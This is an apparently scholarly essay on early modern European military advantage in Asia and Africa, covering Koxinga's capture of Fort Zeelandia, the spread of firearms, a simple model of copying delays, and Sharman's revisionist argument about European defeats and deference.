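Dutch infantry drill did not help the company on Taiwan. Soon after the landing, 240 musketeers marched against a much larger Chinese force on Baxemboy, an island opposite the fort. Their captain had told them that the Chinese would run from the smell of powder and the noise of muskets. The Dutch fired three volleys and hit a number of men, but the rest kept formation and shot back a hail of arrows while another detachment went around behind the Dutch. When the musketeers saw that they were surrounded, many dropped their weapons and fled. According to a review from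 Reed College, the Chinese force numbered a few thousand, and only 80 of the Dutch survived.

The odds explain much of this. Even if every musketeer fired in all three volleys, the Dutch fired only 720 shots. But the Dutch also broke and ran in the war's other field battle, against troops who mostly carried bows and long-handled blades. Andrade concludes that Koxinga's men were much better disciplined. Koxinga trained them himself on a special drilling field, punished officers for small mistakes and distributed written drill instructions. A Dutch captive reported that Koxinga would have liked nothing better than to fight an equal number of Dutchmen in the open. This may have been a bluff, because Koxinga had sent the captive to talk the garrison into surrender.

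Koxinga's artillery was at least as good as that of the Dutch. Albrecht Herport, a Swiss soldier on the Dutch side, wrote that the Chinese guns would be hard to equal anywhere. After one defeat the Dutch commander complained that the enemy's gunners "put our own soldiers to shame". The Dutch did better with mortars that fired exploding shells, which seem to have surprised the Chinese. But not all of Koxinga's guns were Chinese. Late in the siege he received 43 large cannon that his father had apparently ordered years before in Macau, the Portuguese port in southern China.

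### Ships in deep and shallow water

Andrade estimates that in deep water one Dutch warship could take on ten or more war junks. Fighting at sea continued after Fort Zeelandia fell, and in November 1663 a Dutch fleet of fifteen ships met more than a hundred ships of Koxinga's successors. Before the battle, a Chinese commander admitted in a letter to the Dutch admiral that his ships could not fight Dutch ones.

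The number of guns on a Dutch ship, to which Andrade attributes this superiority, cannot fully explain it. A Dutch warship carried thirty or more, and a typical junk eight to ten, so ten junks had 80 to 100 guns between them. The Dutch guns were presumably heavier, and the Dutch hulls certainly were. A book that Koxinga's father published describes Dutch ships as tall as mountains and as sturdy as an iron bucket. The father had also tried to match them. In 1633 he had thirty large junks with up to 36 guns each, but the Dutch destroyed them at anchor in a surprise attack. Koxinga owned a few ships of this kind but apparently did not use them against the Dutch.

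The Dutch lost their advantage near the shore. The main channel into the bay behind Fort Zeelandia was only eight or nine feet deep at low tide, while Koxinga's oared "sand boats" could operate in three feet of water. In September 1661 the Dutch brought warships into the bay to bombard Chinese gun positions, but the water was too shallow for the ships to reach their stations. Dutch shots flew over the target, and some hit their own fort. The Dutch lost two large ships, three smaller ones and 128 men.

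These warships had come to Taiwan only because another Dutch ship had sailed against the monsoon. In East Asia the wind blows from the south in summer and from the north in winter, and ships normally travelled with it. Koxinga timed his landing for the start of the southerly winds so that the garrison could not send for help from Batavia, the company's headquarters on Java, and he said so in a letter to the Dutch governor, Frederik Coyet. But a small yacht, the *Maria*, reached Batavia by way of the Philippines, and a relief fleet arrived at Taiwan on 12 August.

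A sailing ship cannot head straight into the wind, so it has to zigzag upwind. A ship that can point within 60 degrees of the wind covers twice the direct distance, and one that can manage only 75 degrees covers almost four times the distance. Small differences in design can therefore decide whether a voyage is practical. Andrade thinks Dutch ships were much better than junks at sailing upwind. He cites Chinese writers of the period and a crewman on a modern replica of a junk, who told him it could sail only downwind. The replica's captain warned him that there were many types of junk. Junks were faster than Dutch ships with the wind behind them.

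### Nine months outside the fort

Fort Zeelandia was an artillery fortress, but its position below high dunes was a serious weakness. The Dutch had built a small fort, the Utrecht redoubt, to keep enemy guns off the dunes.

At dawn on 25 May 1661 Koxinga's cannon opened fire from the town beside the fort. They made more than 250 holes in the walls but did no serious damage. His soldiers then gathered in the open to prepare an assault, and the Dutch fired on them from several sides at once. As many as 1,000 Chinese died and 800 were wounded.

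Koxinga had taken many Chinese cities with walls far thicker than Zeelandia's. But those walls were not designed to allow this kind of crossfire, and he usually got through by ramming the gates or persuading the defenders to surrender. His methods improved over the following months. In September he attacked the redoubt from protected batteries, so accurately that the defenders fired only one shot in half an hour. The Dutch answered with a new outwork beside it. He then built batteries on Baxemboy and closed the channel to Dutch boats, until the Dutch built their own battery and reopened it.

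On 16 December a German sergeant named Hans Radij, a veteran of several European wars, walked out of the fort and joined the besiegers. Koxinga's next siegeworks were his best yet. On 25 January 1662 some thirty cannon fired about 2,500 shots and wrecked the redoubt within the day. The Chinese built a battery on its ruins, and on 27 January Coyet sent out a messenger with a white flag.

Historians long believed Coyet's story that Radij had revealed the importance of the redoubt. In his 2008 article, Andrade shows that Koxinga had been planning to capture it since May. He accepts that Radij and other European deserters helped with the siegeworks but thinks Koxinga would have taken the fort without them. In his 2011 article, he gives Radij more credit, although the detailed evidence in the 2008 article supports a smaller role.

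The length of the siege also makes the fort seem stronger than it was. After the losses in May, Koxinga was largely content to blockade it while he controlled the rest of the colony. By Meij's account, Koxinga meant to wait until April 1662 for his final attack but moved early because he heard that the Qing had promised the Dutch 7,000 men. Once he committed his heavy guns, the fort lasted two days. Still, he had preferred to wait partly because so many people would die in an assault, and the Dutch had stopped two of his more active attempts to take the fort. His heirs also had great trouble when they attacked another Dutch artillery fortress, in northern Taiwan, a few years later.

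### Opposite lessons from the same war

Two sociologists drew opposite conclusions from Koxinga's victory. In 2006 Joseph Bryant attacked the view that the most advanced Asian societies kept pace with Europe until industrialisation. He asked how Europeans could have spent the previous three centuries encroaching on Asia if this were true. Goldstone (2008), in *Capitalist Origins, the Advent of Modernity, and Coherent Explanation*, replied that Europeans had conquered only parts of Asia that were already divided or falling apart, while China and Japan kept them in a few distant trading posts. He wrote that Chinese fleets "easily" drove the Dutch off Taiwan and that Koxinga's junks, not European ships, controlled the South China Sea. Bryant answered that Koxinga had won only by adopting European military technology.

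Koxinga needed nine months and lost a large part of his army, mostly to hunger and disease, so Goldstone's "easily" is wrong. The Dutch had no clear advantage in artillery or drill on Taiwan, and their best weapon was the deep-water warship. Goldstone, by contrast, granted Europeans an advantage in artillery and drill but denied that they controlled the local seas.

Bryant's reply does not fit the field battles, which Koxinga won with bows and blades. It fits the siege better, since he had guns from Macau and help from European deserters. But such borrowing is ambiguous evidence of European superiority. Historians such as Kenneth Swope argue that Chinese armies could adopt European guns quickly because they had long used firearms of their own. And if Koxinga could buy or hire what he lacked, the European advantage was real but not very secure.

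Andrade at first agreed with Goldstone. In an earlier book, he argued that the Dutch and Spanish could found colonies in Taiwan and the Philippines mainly because China, Korea and Japan were not interested in sea power, and that Koxinga had beaten the Dutch with little trouble. His 2010 article *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel* takes a middle position, accepting that European technology helped at sea but arguing that Asian powers such as Oman and Koxinga's family could copy it and win.

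As he read further in the Dutch and Chinese records, Andrade came to think that Koxinga had nearly lost. He now argues that Europeans had a slight technological lead, mostly in warships and fortresses, which grew slowly until industrialisation made it enormous. He still attributes much of European expansion to Asian states' lack of interest in sea power and to the unusual support European states gave to overseas conquest, so his argument falls well short of claiming general military superiority.

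### How much one war can show

Andrade thinks the Dutch might have won if they had blockaded Koxinga early enough. At a kilogram of food each a day, 20,000 soldiers needed 600 tonnes a month, and much of it had to come from China by sea. By late summer as many as half of Koxinga's troops were unfit to fight, and some of his advisers wanted to go home. Chinese defectors urged the Dutch to use the relief fleet against his rice ships. The Dutch attacked in the bay instead, and a large shipment of rice later reached Koxinga just in time.

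A blockade might have worked, but Andrade's own evidence casts doubt on this. Dutch ships had very little success catching junks near Taiwan, and the coast was so difficult that the relief fleet needed three weeks to begin landing its men. Andrade replies that fear of Dutch ships would have kept many junk captains away. That is plausible, since Koxinga already had trouble getting ships to make the crossing, but nobody can test it.

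Leadership is hard to separate from equipment. Andrade thinks the Dutch lost mainly because Koxinga and his generals led their men better. A Bookish.asia review of his book on the war calls this comparison unfair, because Koxinga was an experienced general and Coyet was a trading company administrator. The same objection applies to the armies. Koxinga brought his main force, whereas the company had a garrison and a hastily assembled relief fleet, with no European state's army behind them. Koxinga did not represent the full strength of China either, since the Qing had already beaten him.

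Local people also influenced the result. Chinese settlers met Koxinga on the beach with wagons full of weapons, which made his landing easier. Some of Taiwan's indigenous peoples later attacked his hungry troops and killed many of them, so his army suffered during the siege from these attacks as well as from the strength of the fort's walls. Without the attacks, he might have pressed the Dutch harder in the autumn.

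The comparison is therefore most convincing where several episodes support the same conclusion, as with Dutch ships in deep water and Chinese difficulties with bastioned forts. It is much weaker evidence that the European lead was growing, because a single war shows the gap at only one date. For a later date, Andrade turns to the Opium War, when Chinese forces used seventeenth-century cannon against nineteenth-century British weapons. But Britain had industrialised by then, so its victory cannot show how much of the gap had already opened by 1750.

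## How firearms and European methods spread to other powers

Koxinga followed a centuries-old practice among Asian rulers when he bought guns from Macau and took in European deserters. Armies in Asia copied one another's gunpowder weapons long before the Portuguese arrived, and at first they mostly copied Chinese ones.

A Chinese military manual of 1044 describes gunpowder weapons, and by the late thirteenth century Chinese soldiers had true guns, in which an explosion drives a ball or arrow out of a metal tube. The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, won power partly with guns. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Andrade cites a Ming rule of 1380 that one soldier in ten should carry a gun.

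In 1388 a Ming general faced the war elephants of a kingdom on what is now China's border with Burma. He put his gunners and archers in three lines. If the first line failed to turn the elephants back, the second was to shoot, and then the third. This was two centuries before Willem Lodewijk of Nassau wrote to his cousin about volley fire. But the order includes no instruction to reload, and reloading was central to the Dutch system.

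The Ming soon lost their lead over their neighbours. Sun (2003), in *Chinese Military Technology and Dai Viet*, shows how Dai Viet, in what is now northern Vietnam, acquired gunpowder technology from China in the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries. Ming armies conquered the country in 1407. According to Lorge (2012), in *Southeast Asia*, the Vietnamese absorbed much of the invaders' technology and, once they could use guns well enough, drove them out in 1427. The Ming also learned from the Vietnamese, since a captured Vietnamese prince made guns for them.

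Sun and Lorge both see a military revolution in China well before the one Roberts described in Europe. But Subrahmanyam and Parker write that gunpowder weapons did not play a major role in Chinese warfare by the time European fleets reached Asia. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier wars, though it may describe the quiet decades around 1500.

### How the knowledge travelled

Armies in western India were using firearms by the 1490s, before the Portuguese arrived, and had probably acquired them through contacts with Egypt and the Ottoman Empire. In 1526 Babur, the founder of the Mughal empire, defeated the sultan of Delhi at Panipat with musketeers who fired from behind a row of carts roped together. Babur wrote that he had tied the carts "after the Anatolian manner", and one of his two artillery experts was very probably a former Ottoman subject. The Ottomans had learned to fight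 this way in the 1440s from the Hungarians, who had learned it from Bohemian rebels. The tactic took about a century to spread from central Europe to Delhi, mostly through Muslim armies.

European renegades, who left Portuguese service or deserted their ships to work for Asian rulers, spread military knowledge more directly. Subrahmanyam and Parker put their number at perhaps 5,000 in and around India by 1600, and say even more experts came from Ottoman lands. Their pay fell in the seventeenth century as Indian craftsmen gained experience. Even so, when the Mughal prince Aurangzeb fought his brothers for the throne in 1658, his generals needed Dutch experts to show them how to use gunpowder mines against the port of Surat. In the eighteenth century, Indian states such as Mysore hired French officers to train infantry.

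China acquired European firearms and methods mainly through capture, as in the sea fights with the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522, and later through Macau. Sim (2017) argues in *Early Ming's Skirmishes and Clashes with the Portuguese* that these fights pushed the Ming to rebuild their coastal forces two or three decades before piracy became severe. The Ming also built "centipede ships", oared vessels apparently modelled on Portuguese galleys, but stopped in 1534. Macau then supplied military knowledge until the dynasty fell. Jesuit missionaries at court cast cannon for the last Ming emperor and later for the Qing.

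The first copies usually appeared soon after a gunmaker got hold of an example:

| Who made the copies | What they copied | First met or captured | First local copies | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunmakers in Goa | Portuguese firearms | 1498 | by 1513 | 15 years at most |
| Ming China | Portuguese breech-loading cannon | 1522 | 1523 | 1 year |
| Japan | Portuguese muskets | 1543 | 1544 | about 1 year |
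| Korea | Japanese muskets | 1592 | 1593 | about 1 year |
| The Manchus | European-style heavy cannon | 1626 | 1631 | 5 years |

Some copies of European firearms were excellent. In 1513 Albuquerque told his king that Goa's iron guns were better made than Germany's. But gunmakers in Goa already knew Ottoman and Egyptian methods, so the quality of their guns is not clear evidence of how well they copied European ones.

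An account written some sixty years later dates the arrival of muskets in Japan to 1543, when the lord of Tanegashima, an island in the south, bought two from Portuguese traders who had come on a Chinese ship. His smith could copy everything except the screw that closed the back of the barrel, which a Portuguese smith taught him to make the next year. Japan's most famous early battle with massed muskets, Nagashino, came only in 1575. Hoffman follows Parker in crediting the Japanese with volley fire about twenty years before western Europeans. Many historians doubt that the musketeers at Nagashino fired in rotating ranks, because the story comes from later sources, but Japanese troops were training in volley fire by the time they invaded Korea in 1592.

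### Ottoman and Native American armies

The Ottomans had cannon by the late fourteenth century, and a Hungarian gunfounder cast one of the largest they used against Constantinople in 1453. Subrahmanyam and Parker suggest that the Ottomans kept up with Europe better than the Mughals did because they had to. No European army fought the Mughals until the eighteenth century, whereas the Ottomans fought the Habsburgs for generations. In the Ottoman-Habsburg war of 1593–1606, the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, changed how they fired in volleys, and they may have improved on the European technique.

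Hoffman thinks Ottoman gunmaking may have fallen behind even earlier. In 1572 Venetian founders examined cannon captured from the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto the year before, and found the metal so poor that they decided to melt the guns down and add new metal. Soldiers at the time salvaged even the clothes of dead comrades, so Hoffman considers the decision not to reuse the guns as they were strong evidence of European superiority. But this evidence concerns the guns of one fleet. Ágoston, who has studied the Ottoman arms industry in detail, thinks Europe's lead was minimal until the late seventeenth century, although he accepts that European experts sold their skills to the Ottomans and not the reverse.

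By the eighteenth century, the delays were much longer. Western European infantry had replaced the pike with the bayonet by about 1700, but Sultan Selim III did not begin raising a new infantry force with bayonets and European drill until 1793. The Janissaries saw these troops as a threat to their position, and in 1807 they helped to overthrow him. The Ottomans could buy bayonets easily enough, but the sultan could not reorganise his army without challenging men who had the power to depose him.

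In North America, Native peoples quickly learned to use guns but depended on Europeans to supply them. A French missionary held captive by the Mohawks, who lived near Dutch traders on the Hudson, reported nearly 300 guns among them in 1643. Many Native fighters preferred flintlocks to matchlocks, whose smouldering cord could give away an ambush. During the 1675–76 war in New England, Native smiths repaired guns, but their side could not make gunpowder and ran short. A colony could therefore weaken an opponent by cutting off trade, unless rival colonies supplied the opponent instead.

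Horses, unlike firearms, could breed, so a people who had a herd and knew how to care for it no longer needed a Spanish supplier. Horses spread north from New Mexico in the seventeenth century. The Comanches moved onto the southern plains as mounted hunters and warriors, and by the middle of the eighteenth century they were the strongest power there. The Spaniards had lost one of the main advantages they had held in Mexico and Peru.

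### Why some things were hard to copy

A founder could not learn to cast a large gun just by looking at one. In October 1526, Babur watched his expert, Ustad Ali Quli, cast a mortar. Molten bronze flowed from eight furnaces into the mould but stopped before the mould was full. The gun still turned out well, but another of Ali Quli's guns shattered the first time it was fired. In 1545 an exploding cannon killed Sher Shah, the ruler who had driven Babur's son out of India.

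Armies also had to learn how to use their guns. In 1520 the sultan of Bijapur brought at least 400 heavy guns to a battle near Raichur, in southern India, and lost to the cavalry of Vijayanagara, a neighbouring empire. The historian Richard Eaton, whom Subrahmanyam and Parker quote, thinks the gunners could not reload before the horsemen reached them. He treats the defeat as a necessary step in learning to use field artillery.

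Indian rulers made little effort to copy European fortresses, and they may have had good reason, since those who already had strong forts would have gained little by paying for bastions. The sultanate of Golconda had 66 forts, most of them on high rocks that attackers could reach by only one route. The Old Fort at Delhi had walls about fifty feet thick. When the emperor Aurangzeb besieged Golconda in 1687, he brought 100,000 men and about 100 siege guns, but the guns never got close enough to do much damage. His engineers placed three mines under the walls, each with sixteen tons of gunpowder. Two blew back on his own troops after the defenders dug into them, and the third failed to explode. His army got in after eight months, when a nobleman opened a gate.

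Warships and standing armies depended more on money and government than muskets did. One workshop could copy a musket, but keeping thousands of musketeers in training required regular taxes, and a navy needed crews, which Nader Shah had struggled to find in Persia.

The historian Kenneth Chase argues in *Firearms: A Global History to 1700* (2003) that how quickly rulers adopted guns depended on whom they had to fight. Early muskets worked well for infantry fighting other infantry or defending walls, but badly against the fast-moving nomads of the steppe. Hoffman later based part of his account of China on this point. Western Europe and Japan were the two regions with advanced metalworking that did not face nomads, and Chase thinks this is why they developed muskets furthest.

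Japan is good evidence for Chase's argument, since it adopted the musket more eagerly than China despite having no comparable gunmaking tradition. Ming commanders had mixed feelings about muskets even after facing them in Korea. India fits the argument less well. The Mughals used plenty of firearms but relied on heavy cavalry to win battles, even though their main opponents were other Indian states rather than nomads. Andrade's evidence of Chinese guns on the steppe also suggests that Chase draws the contrast between nomads and other opponents too sharply.

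### Does a fast copier catch up?

Revisionists take quick adoption as evidence that European advantages did not last. On this view, if Japan could make muskets within a year, Europe's lead in muskets mattered very little. Hoffman replies that China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire all became skilled with firearms but had still fallen behind by the late seventeenth century. Andrade likewise argues that China copied quickly but Europe still led in some weapons. Rulers who quickly copied European guns could still be behind if European gunmakers had since improved them.

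A simple model shows how large such a lead could be. Suppose that the leader's capability rises by a fixed amount r each year and that the copier always has what the leader had d years ago:

Leader: L(t) = L₀ + r × t

Copier: C(t) = L(t − d) = L(t) − r × d

The gap is r × d, the rate of improvement multiplied by the copying delay. If capability instead grows by a fixed percentage each year, the leader's advantage compounds and is somewhat larger. Hoffman's estimates of French infantry firepower imply growth of about 1.5 percent a year between 1600 and 1750. The table applies that rate to delays from the cases above, purely to show the scale:

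| Delay | Where the delay comes from | r × d | Leader's advantage with compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Japan's first musket | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 years | The Manchus' first heavy cannon | 7.5% | 8% |
| 32 years | From Japan's first contact to Nagashino | 48% | 61% |
| 93 years | Bayonets in the Ottoman army | 140% | 299% |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different delays. The European lead looks trivial if one counts the time until another power first copied a weapon, but substantial if one counts the time until its whole army could use the weapon well. The second measure better predicts who would win a battle. But even a 61 percent advantage per man would not make up for odds like those on Taiwan, where Koxinga landed with about twenty times as many men as the Dutch had. A power that copies weapons can therefore stay behind for centuries without the power it copies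 having general military superiority.

In the model, the leader's percentage advantage widens only if the leader improves faster or the copier takes longer to copy. If the leader stops improving, the gap closes after d years. The model also assumes that copiers never invent anything, which was untrue of the Chinese. By the 1640s, Chinese gunmakers were casting cannon with an iron core inside a bronze shell. Andrade considers these better in some respects than European guns of the time.

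### When China kept pace

In *The Gunpowder Age*, Andrade argues that European guns first moved ahead of Chinese ones in about 1450, partly because China was fighting fewer wars and partly because of its walls. Medieval European walls were often only about two metres thick, so guns that could knock them down were worth building. The walls of major Chinese cities were commonly ten metres thick or more at the base, with a core of packed earth that absorbed the shot. Chinese gunners therefore had little use for wall-battering guns and kept making small ones, while Europeans developed longer barrels. This explanation is attractive because the longer guns also proved useful at sea and in the field.

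Andrade thinks China then caught up with Europe in guns and drill and roughly kept pace from about 1550 to 1700. The main exceptions were warships and artillery fortresses. Chinese commanders had good reason to copy quickly because they were fighting pirates, the Japanese, the Manchus and one another.

In the eighteenth century, both parts of the lag seem to have grown. In 1742 the English mathematician Benjamin Robins described how to measure a musket ball's speed by firing it into a heavy hanging block and recording how far the block swung. His experiments showed that air slowed fast projectiles far more than gunners had believed. Andrade argues that this kind of science helped Europeans design better artillery without waiting for the next war. China, meanwhile, had few strong enemies after 1760 and little reason to pay foreign experts. Because the two changes overlapped, we cannot tell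 from the Chinese case which mattered more.

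## The revisionist case: defeats and deference in Asia and Africa

If China matched European guns and drill until about 1700, Europeans traded for two centuries on the coast of an empire they had little hope of beating on land. Revisionists think Europeans were in much the same position across most of Asia and Africa. Sharman makes this case most fully, in his 2018 article and in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), a short book that covers the period from Cortés to the end of the European empires.

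The revisionist case built on earlier scholarship. In *Western Arms in Maritime Asia in the Early Phases of Expansion* (1980), the historian P. J. Marshall noted that academic historians of empire had lost interest in battles. From the early nineteenth century, a European power that made an adequate effort could usually count on winning in the end, so historians took Europeans' ability to conquer colonies for granted and argued about why they wanted them. Marshall examined the earlier centuries, when the outcome was much less certain.

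William R. Thompson (1999), in *The Military Superiority Thesis and the Ascendancy of Western Eurasia in the World System*, compared five cases, from Mexico and Peru to Southeast Asia. He concluded that some targets were more vulnerable than others, and that allies and the growth of world trade mattered at least as much as weapons. Superiority at sea may have mattered most in getting Europeans to the coasts of Africa and Asia and keeping them alive there. Black likewise urges historians to treat military traditions outside Europe as strong and independent, instead of measuring them by how closely they followed Europe's.

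### Sharman's premises

Sharman's argument has three steps:

1. European expeditions overseas lacked the main features of the military revolution.
2. Rulers in Asia and much of Africa had similar weapons and far more soldiers, and they often beat Europeans who challenged them on land.
3. Military innovation therefore cannot explain European expansion, and local support and deference explain it better.

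The first step does not rule out a military advantage. Erik Odegard (2022), reviewing *The First World Empire*, a collection on Portuguese warfare, points out that historians use "military revolution" for two different processes: the growth of stronger states in Europe under the pressure of war, and the success of European ways of fighting abroad. Portugal's state may not have developed as the theory predicts, while its ships and skill in sieges still gave it an advantage in Asia.

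In *Una visión global sobre la Revolución Militar* (2022), David Abián Cubillo argues that Sharman defines the military revolution too narrowly. Sharman takes the battle of Breitenfeld in 1631 as his model and finds nothing like it in the conquest of Mexico, more than a century earlier. He also treats the private character of the chartered companies as evidence against the thesis, although private contractors raised many of the armies that fought in Europe. These objections are fair, but Abián Cubillo stretches the thesis much as Hoffman does, by counting warships, logistics and steel swords as evidence for it.

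Sharman mainly criticizes what Parker wrote in 1976 and 1988, and Parker has since qualified his claims. In *The Cambridge History of Warfare*, Parker denies that the West had universal technological superiority. He rates the bows of Asian horse archers above Western weapons until volley fire and field artillery arrived in the early seventeenth century. The two men therefore disagree less about the sixteenth century than their titles suggest. They disagree more about forts and ships, and about the years between 1600 and 1750.

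Sharman also questions whether war teaches rulers what works, as Hoffman's tournament model requires. People at the time often credited victory to God, and a battle has too many causes for anyone to draw a clear lesson from it. He cites the Mapuche of southern Chile, who still used bows and had no central state in the early nineteenth century, yet remained unconquered. But as Abián Cubillo notes, Sharman himself says that the Mapuche survived largely because they adopted horses and firearms within a few decades, which suggests that they learned well from war.

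### A record of defeats

Europeans lost to Asian and African powers throughout the period. Besides Koxinga's capture of Fort Zeelandia, the main defeats include the following, though many of the numbers are rough estimates.

| Date and place | European side | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1521–22, near Canton | A few Portuguese ships each year | Ming coastal fleets | The Portuguese escaped in 1521 and lost two ships in 1522 |
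| 1578, Alcácer Quibir | 16,000–20,000 men under the king of Portugal | Perhaps 50,000 Moroccans | The king died; nearly all his men died or became prisoners |
| 1622, Hormuz | A Portuguese island fortress | A Persian army with English company ships | The garrison surrendered after about ten weeks |
| 1632, Hughli in Bengal | A Portuguese trading settlement | A Mughal army | The town fell after about three months |
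| 1650, Muscat | Portuguese forts and garrison | The imam of Oman | The garrison surrendered |
| 1686–90, Bengal and Bombay | English company ships and several hundred soldiers | Mughal provincial forces and an allied fleet | The company begged for pardon and paid a fine |
| 1696–98, Mombasa | A few dozen Portuguese with local soldiers | An Omani army | The fort fell after 33 months |
| 1739, Bassein | A walled Portuguese city | A large Maratha army | The city surrendered after about three months |
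| 1741, Colachel | A few hundred Dutch company troops | The army of Travancore | The Dutch surrendered |

The battle of Alcácer Quibir is the best evidence for Sharman's argument. King Sebastian brought Portugal's main army, with German, Spanish and Italian mercenaries, to restore a deposed sultan in Morocco, only a few days' sail from Lisbon. He marched inland, away from his fleet. The Moroccans had field guns and many trained musketeers, and their cavalry surrounded his army. Sebastian died without children, and within two years the Portuguese crown had passed to the king of Spain.

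The English company's war against the Mughals was much smaller. Its directors wanted better terms of trade and a fortified base in Bengal, so they sent a squadron with about 600 soldiers and began seizing Indian ships. The soldiers had to abandon Hughli and then lost many men to fever on a swampy island downriver. In 1689 Sidi Yaqub, an admiral in Mughal service, landed on Bombay and besieged the English in their fort for more than a year. The company's envoys submitted to the emperor Aurangzeb, who pardoned the company in return for 150,000 rupees and the goods it had taken.

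Submission then brought the English much of what they had failed to win by force. They returned to Bengal in 1690 and founded the settlement that became Calcutta, and the next year they won the right to trade in the province for a fixed 3,000 rupees a year instead of customs duties. But their ships had damaged Mughal trade, which gave Aurangzeb a reason to settle, so they were not bargaining purely from weakness.

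Some of the other defeats are weaker evidence than they look. At Hormuz the Persians needed English ships to cross to the island and to deal with the Portuguese fleet, so a European company helped to defeat a European power. At Mombasa, Sharman treats the tiny garrison of Fort Jesus as a departure from the military revolution, which he associates with heavily manned fortresses. Abián Cubillo replies that historians never claimed that a single fort needed many defenders. The small garrison at Mombasa held out for almost three years, while disease killed most of its men.

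Bassein was a more serious loss. The Portuguese had held it since 1534 as the centre of a rich coastal province. The Marathas, who had built the strongest state in western India, took the city and most of the province after their engineers broke the city's walls with gunpowder mines. Carvalhal and his co-authors, writing in Black's collection, describe research by Sidh Losa Mendiratta which found that the Portuguese defended the countryside largely with tower houses and fortified manors, of a kind common in Portugal before 1500. Even after two centuries of rule, they had installed only part of the new system of fortification in the province.

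When Travancore, a small kingdom near the southern tip of India, defeated a Dutch company force at Colachel, it captured an officer named Eustachius de Lannoy. He entered the king's service and spent more than three decades training Travancore's army and building its forts. The victory shows that an Indian state could beat a company landing force, and de Lannoy's later career suggests that the king still thought European expertise worth having.

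### How deference worked

Sharman describes expansion as a story of "European deference and subordination" as much as of domination. This usually meant a bargain in which Europeans brought presents, paid duties or rent, and accepted limits on where they could live and what they could build.

The Portuguese reached such a bargain with China after the defeats of 1521 and 1522. They came back as smugglers, and from about 1557 local officials let them settle at Macau, a small peninsula near Canton. The Portuguese paid a ground rent of 500 taels a year, about 19 kilograms of silver. In the 1570s the Chinese built a wall with a gate across the neck of the peninsula. Macau grew almost no food, so officials could force the town to accept their terms by closing the gate.

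Both sides benefited from this. The Ming government had banned direct trade with Japan, where Chinese silk fetched high prices, so the Portuguese carried silk there and brought back Japanese silver. Chinese merchants gained a market, and officials collected revenue. The arrangement also kept the foreigners in one place, where officials could watch them. The Portuguese paid rent at Macau until the 1840s.

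Japan's rulers were stricter. They expelled the Portuguese in 1639 because they feared Christianity, and when Macau sent an embassy the next year to ask them to reconsider, they executed 61 of its members. In 1641 they moved the Dutch company to Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour roughly 120 metres long and 75 wide. The Dutch paid rent for the island, needed permission to cross its guarded bridge, and couldn't worship in public. For most of the period, the chief merchant travelled to the shogun's court every year to bow and present gifts.

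In return, the Dutch became the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan, and for decades they exported large amounts of silver and copper. The shoguns got foreign goods and a regular written report on events abroad. During the same years, the Dutch company was fighting wars of conquest in the Spice Islands. Its directors accepted humiliation or used force depending on what they expected each to bring in.

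India's rulers allowed Europeans more freedom. According to Abián Cubillo, Sharman argues that the Mughals did not see a self-governing trading settlement as a challenge to their sovereignty, as long as it obeyed their rules. The historian Jos Gommans, whom Subrahmanyam and Parker quote, says that the Mughals usually tried to absorb enemies through long negotiation and seldom set out to destroy them. The Portuguese at Hughli benefited from this approach when the emperor let them return a year after the Mughals captured the town.

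Weak European traders could stay for generations because they were useful to local rulers and seemed harmless. A few hundred merchants could not threaten the throne, and they brought silver. A ruler could also punish them without a battle by cutting off their trade or food. If one company became troublesome, its rivals were eager to take its place. Rulers had no urgent reason to expel Europeans whom they could easily remove later.

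A European company's deference to a local ruler shows that fighting was unprofitable, but military weakness is only one possible reason for that. Suppose a company earns £50,000 a year in a port after paying £10,000 in duties and presents. A war to abolish those payments would cost £60,000 and stop trade for two years, losing another £100,000. Even if victory were certain, the company would need sixteen years of saved payments to recover the £160,000, so it might defer to a ruler it could beat.

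Europeans' private writings support the same conclusion. The publisher's summary of *Empires of the Weak* describes Europeans as "overawed" by the great eastern empires, and some surely were, but Subrahmanyam and Parker quote several who were not. In 1584 the Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci wrote that two or three Japanese pirate ships could capture large Chinese cities, and that China's town walls lacked flanking fire. Adriano de las Cortes, a Spanish Jesuit who spent almost a year watching Chinese garrison troops in 1625, thought their drill looked more like a game than preparation for war. Some Spaniards and Portuguese even claimed that a few hundred soldiers could conquer China.

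In 1586 Spanish officials in Manila sent their king a detailed plan to invade China with more than 10,000 men. They were almost certainly wrong to think it could succeed, judging by the discipline of Koxinga's army in the following century. The king did not take up the plan. A European could despise an Asian army and still conclude that a war against it would be too expensive.

### Choosing the encounters

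Peter Gordon, in the *Asian Review of Books*, quotes Sharman's complaint that historians have strung European victories from Malacca to Plassey together into "a false story of four centuries of Western dominance". Sharman is right about this, but the same objection applies to the table of defeats above, since a list of victories or defeats cannot show how often Europeans won or lost.

Subrahmanyam and Parker describe several encounters that a fairer sample would include. In 1502 a Portuguese squadron of five caravels and three larger warships met some twenty large and seventy small Indian ships off the Malabar coast. The Portuguese sailed through them in a line, firing their heavy guns at the waterline, then turned and did it again. They sank several ships and suffered hardly any harm. On land, Malacca resisted numerous sieges by its neighbours over 130 years. European artillery fortresses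 on the South Asian mainland also usually withstood local attacks.

The Dutch capture of Makassar is the hardest case for the revisionists. Makassar was a rich port in what is now eastern Indonesia, and its sultans had fortified it well. The main fortress had four bastions, twenty heavy guns given by Europeans, and walls fourteen feet thick on the seaward side. By the 1660s a wall studded with forts ran along more than seven miles of seafront. In 1667 a Dutch fleet of 35 ships bombarded the forts until the city made peace. Two years later the Dutch returned to besiege it.

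After six months of fighting, the Dutch exploded a mine that opened a breach twenty yards wide. Their musketeers reportedly fired 30,000 rounds, and it still took ten days to capture the fortress. The Dutch had help from Bugis allies from the same island. Even so, a company that had lost Taiwan seven years earlier took a strongly fortified Asian capital by siege, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Europeans could survive in Asia only by permission.

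Europeans tended to attack where they expected to win and to petition otherwise. When the Portuguese attacked Malacca in 1511, the city had more than 100,000 people but no regular fortifications, and they knew from captives that it was short of gunners and powder. They never attempted anything similar against Canton after 1522. A count of battles therefore makes Europeans look stronger than they were, because it leaves out the empires they didn't dare to attack.

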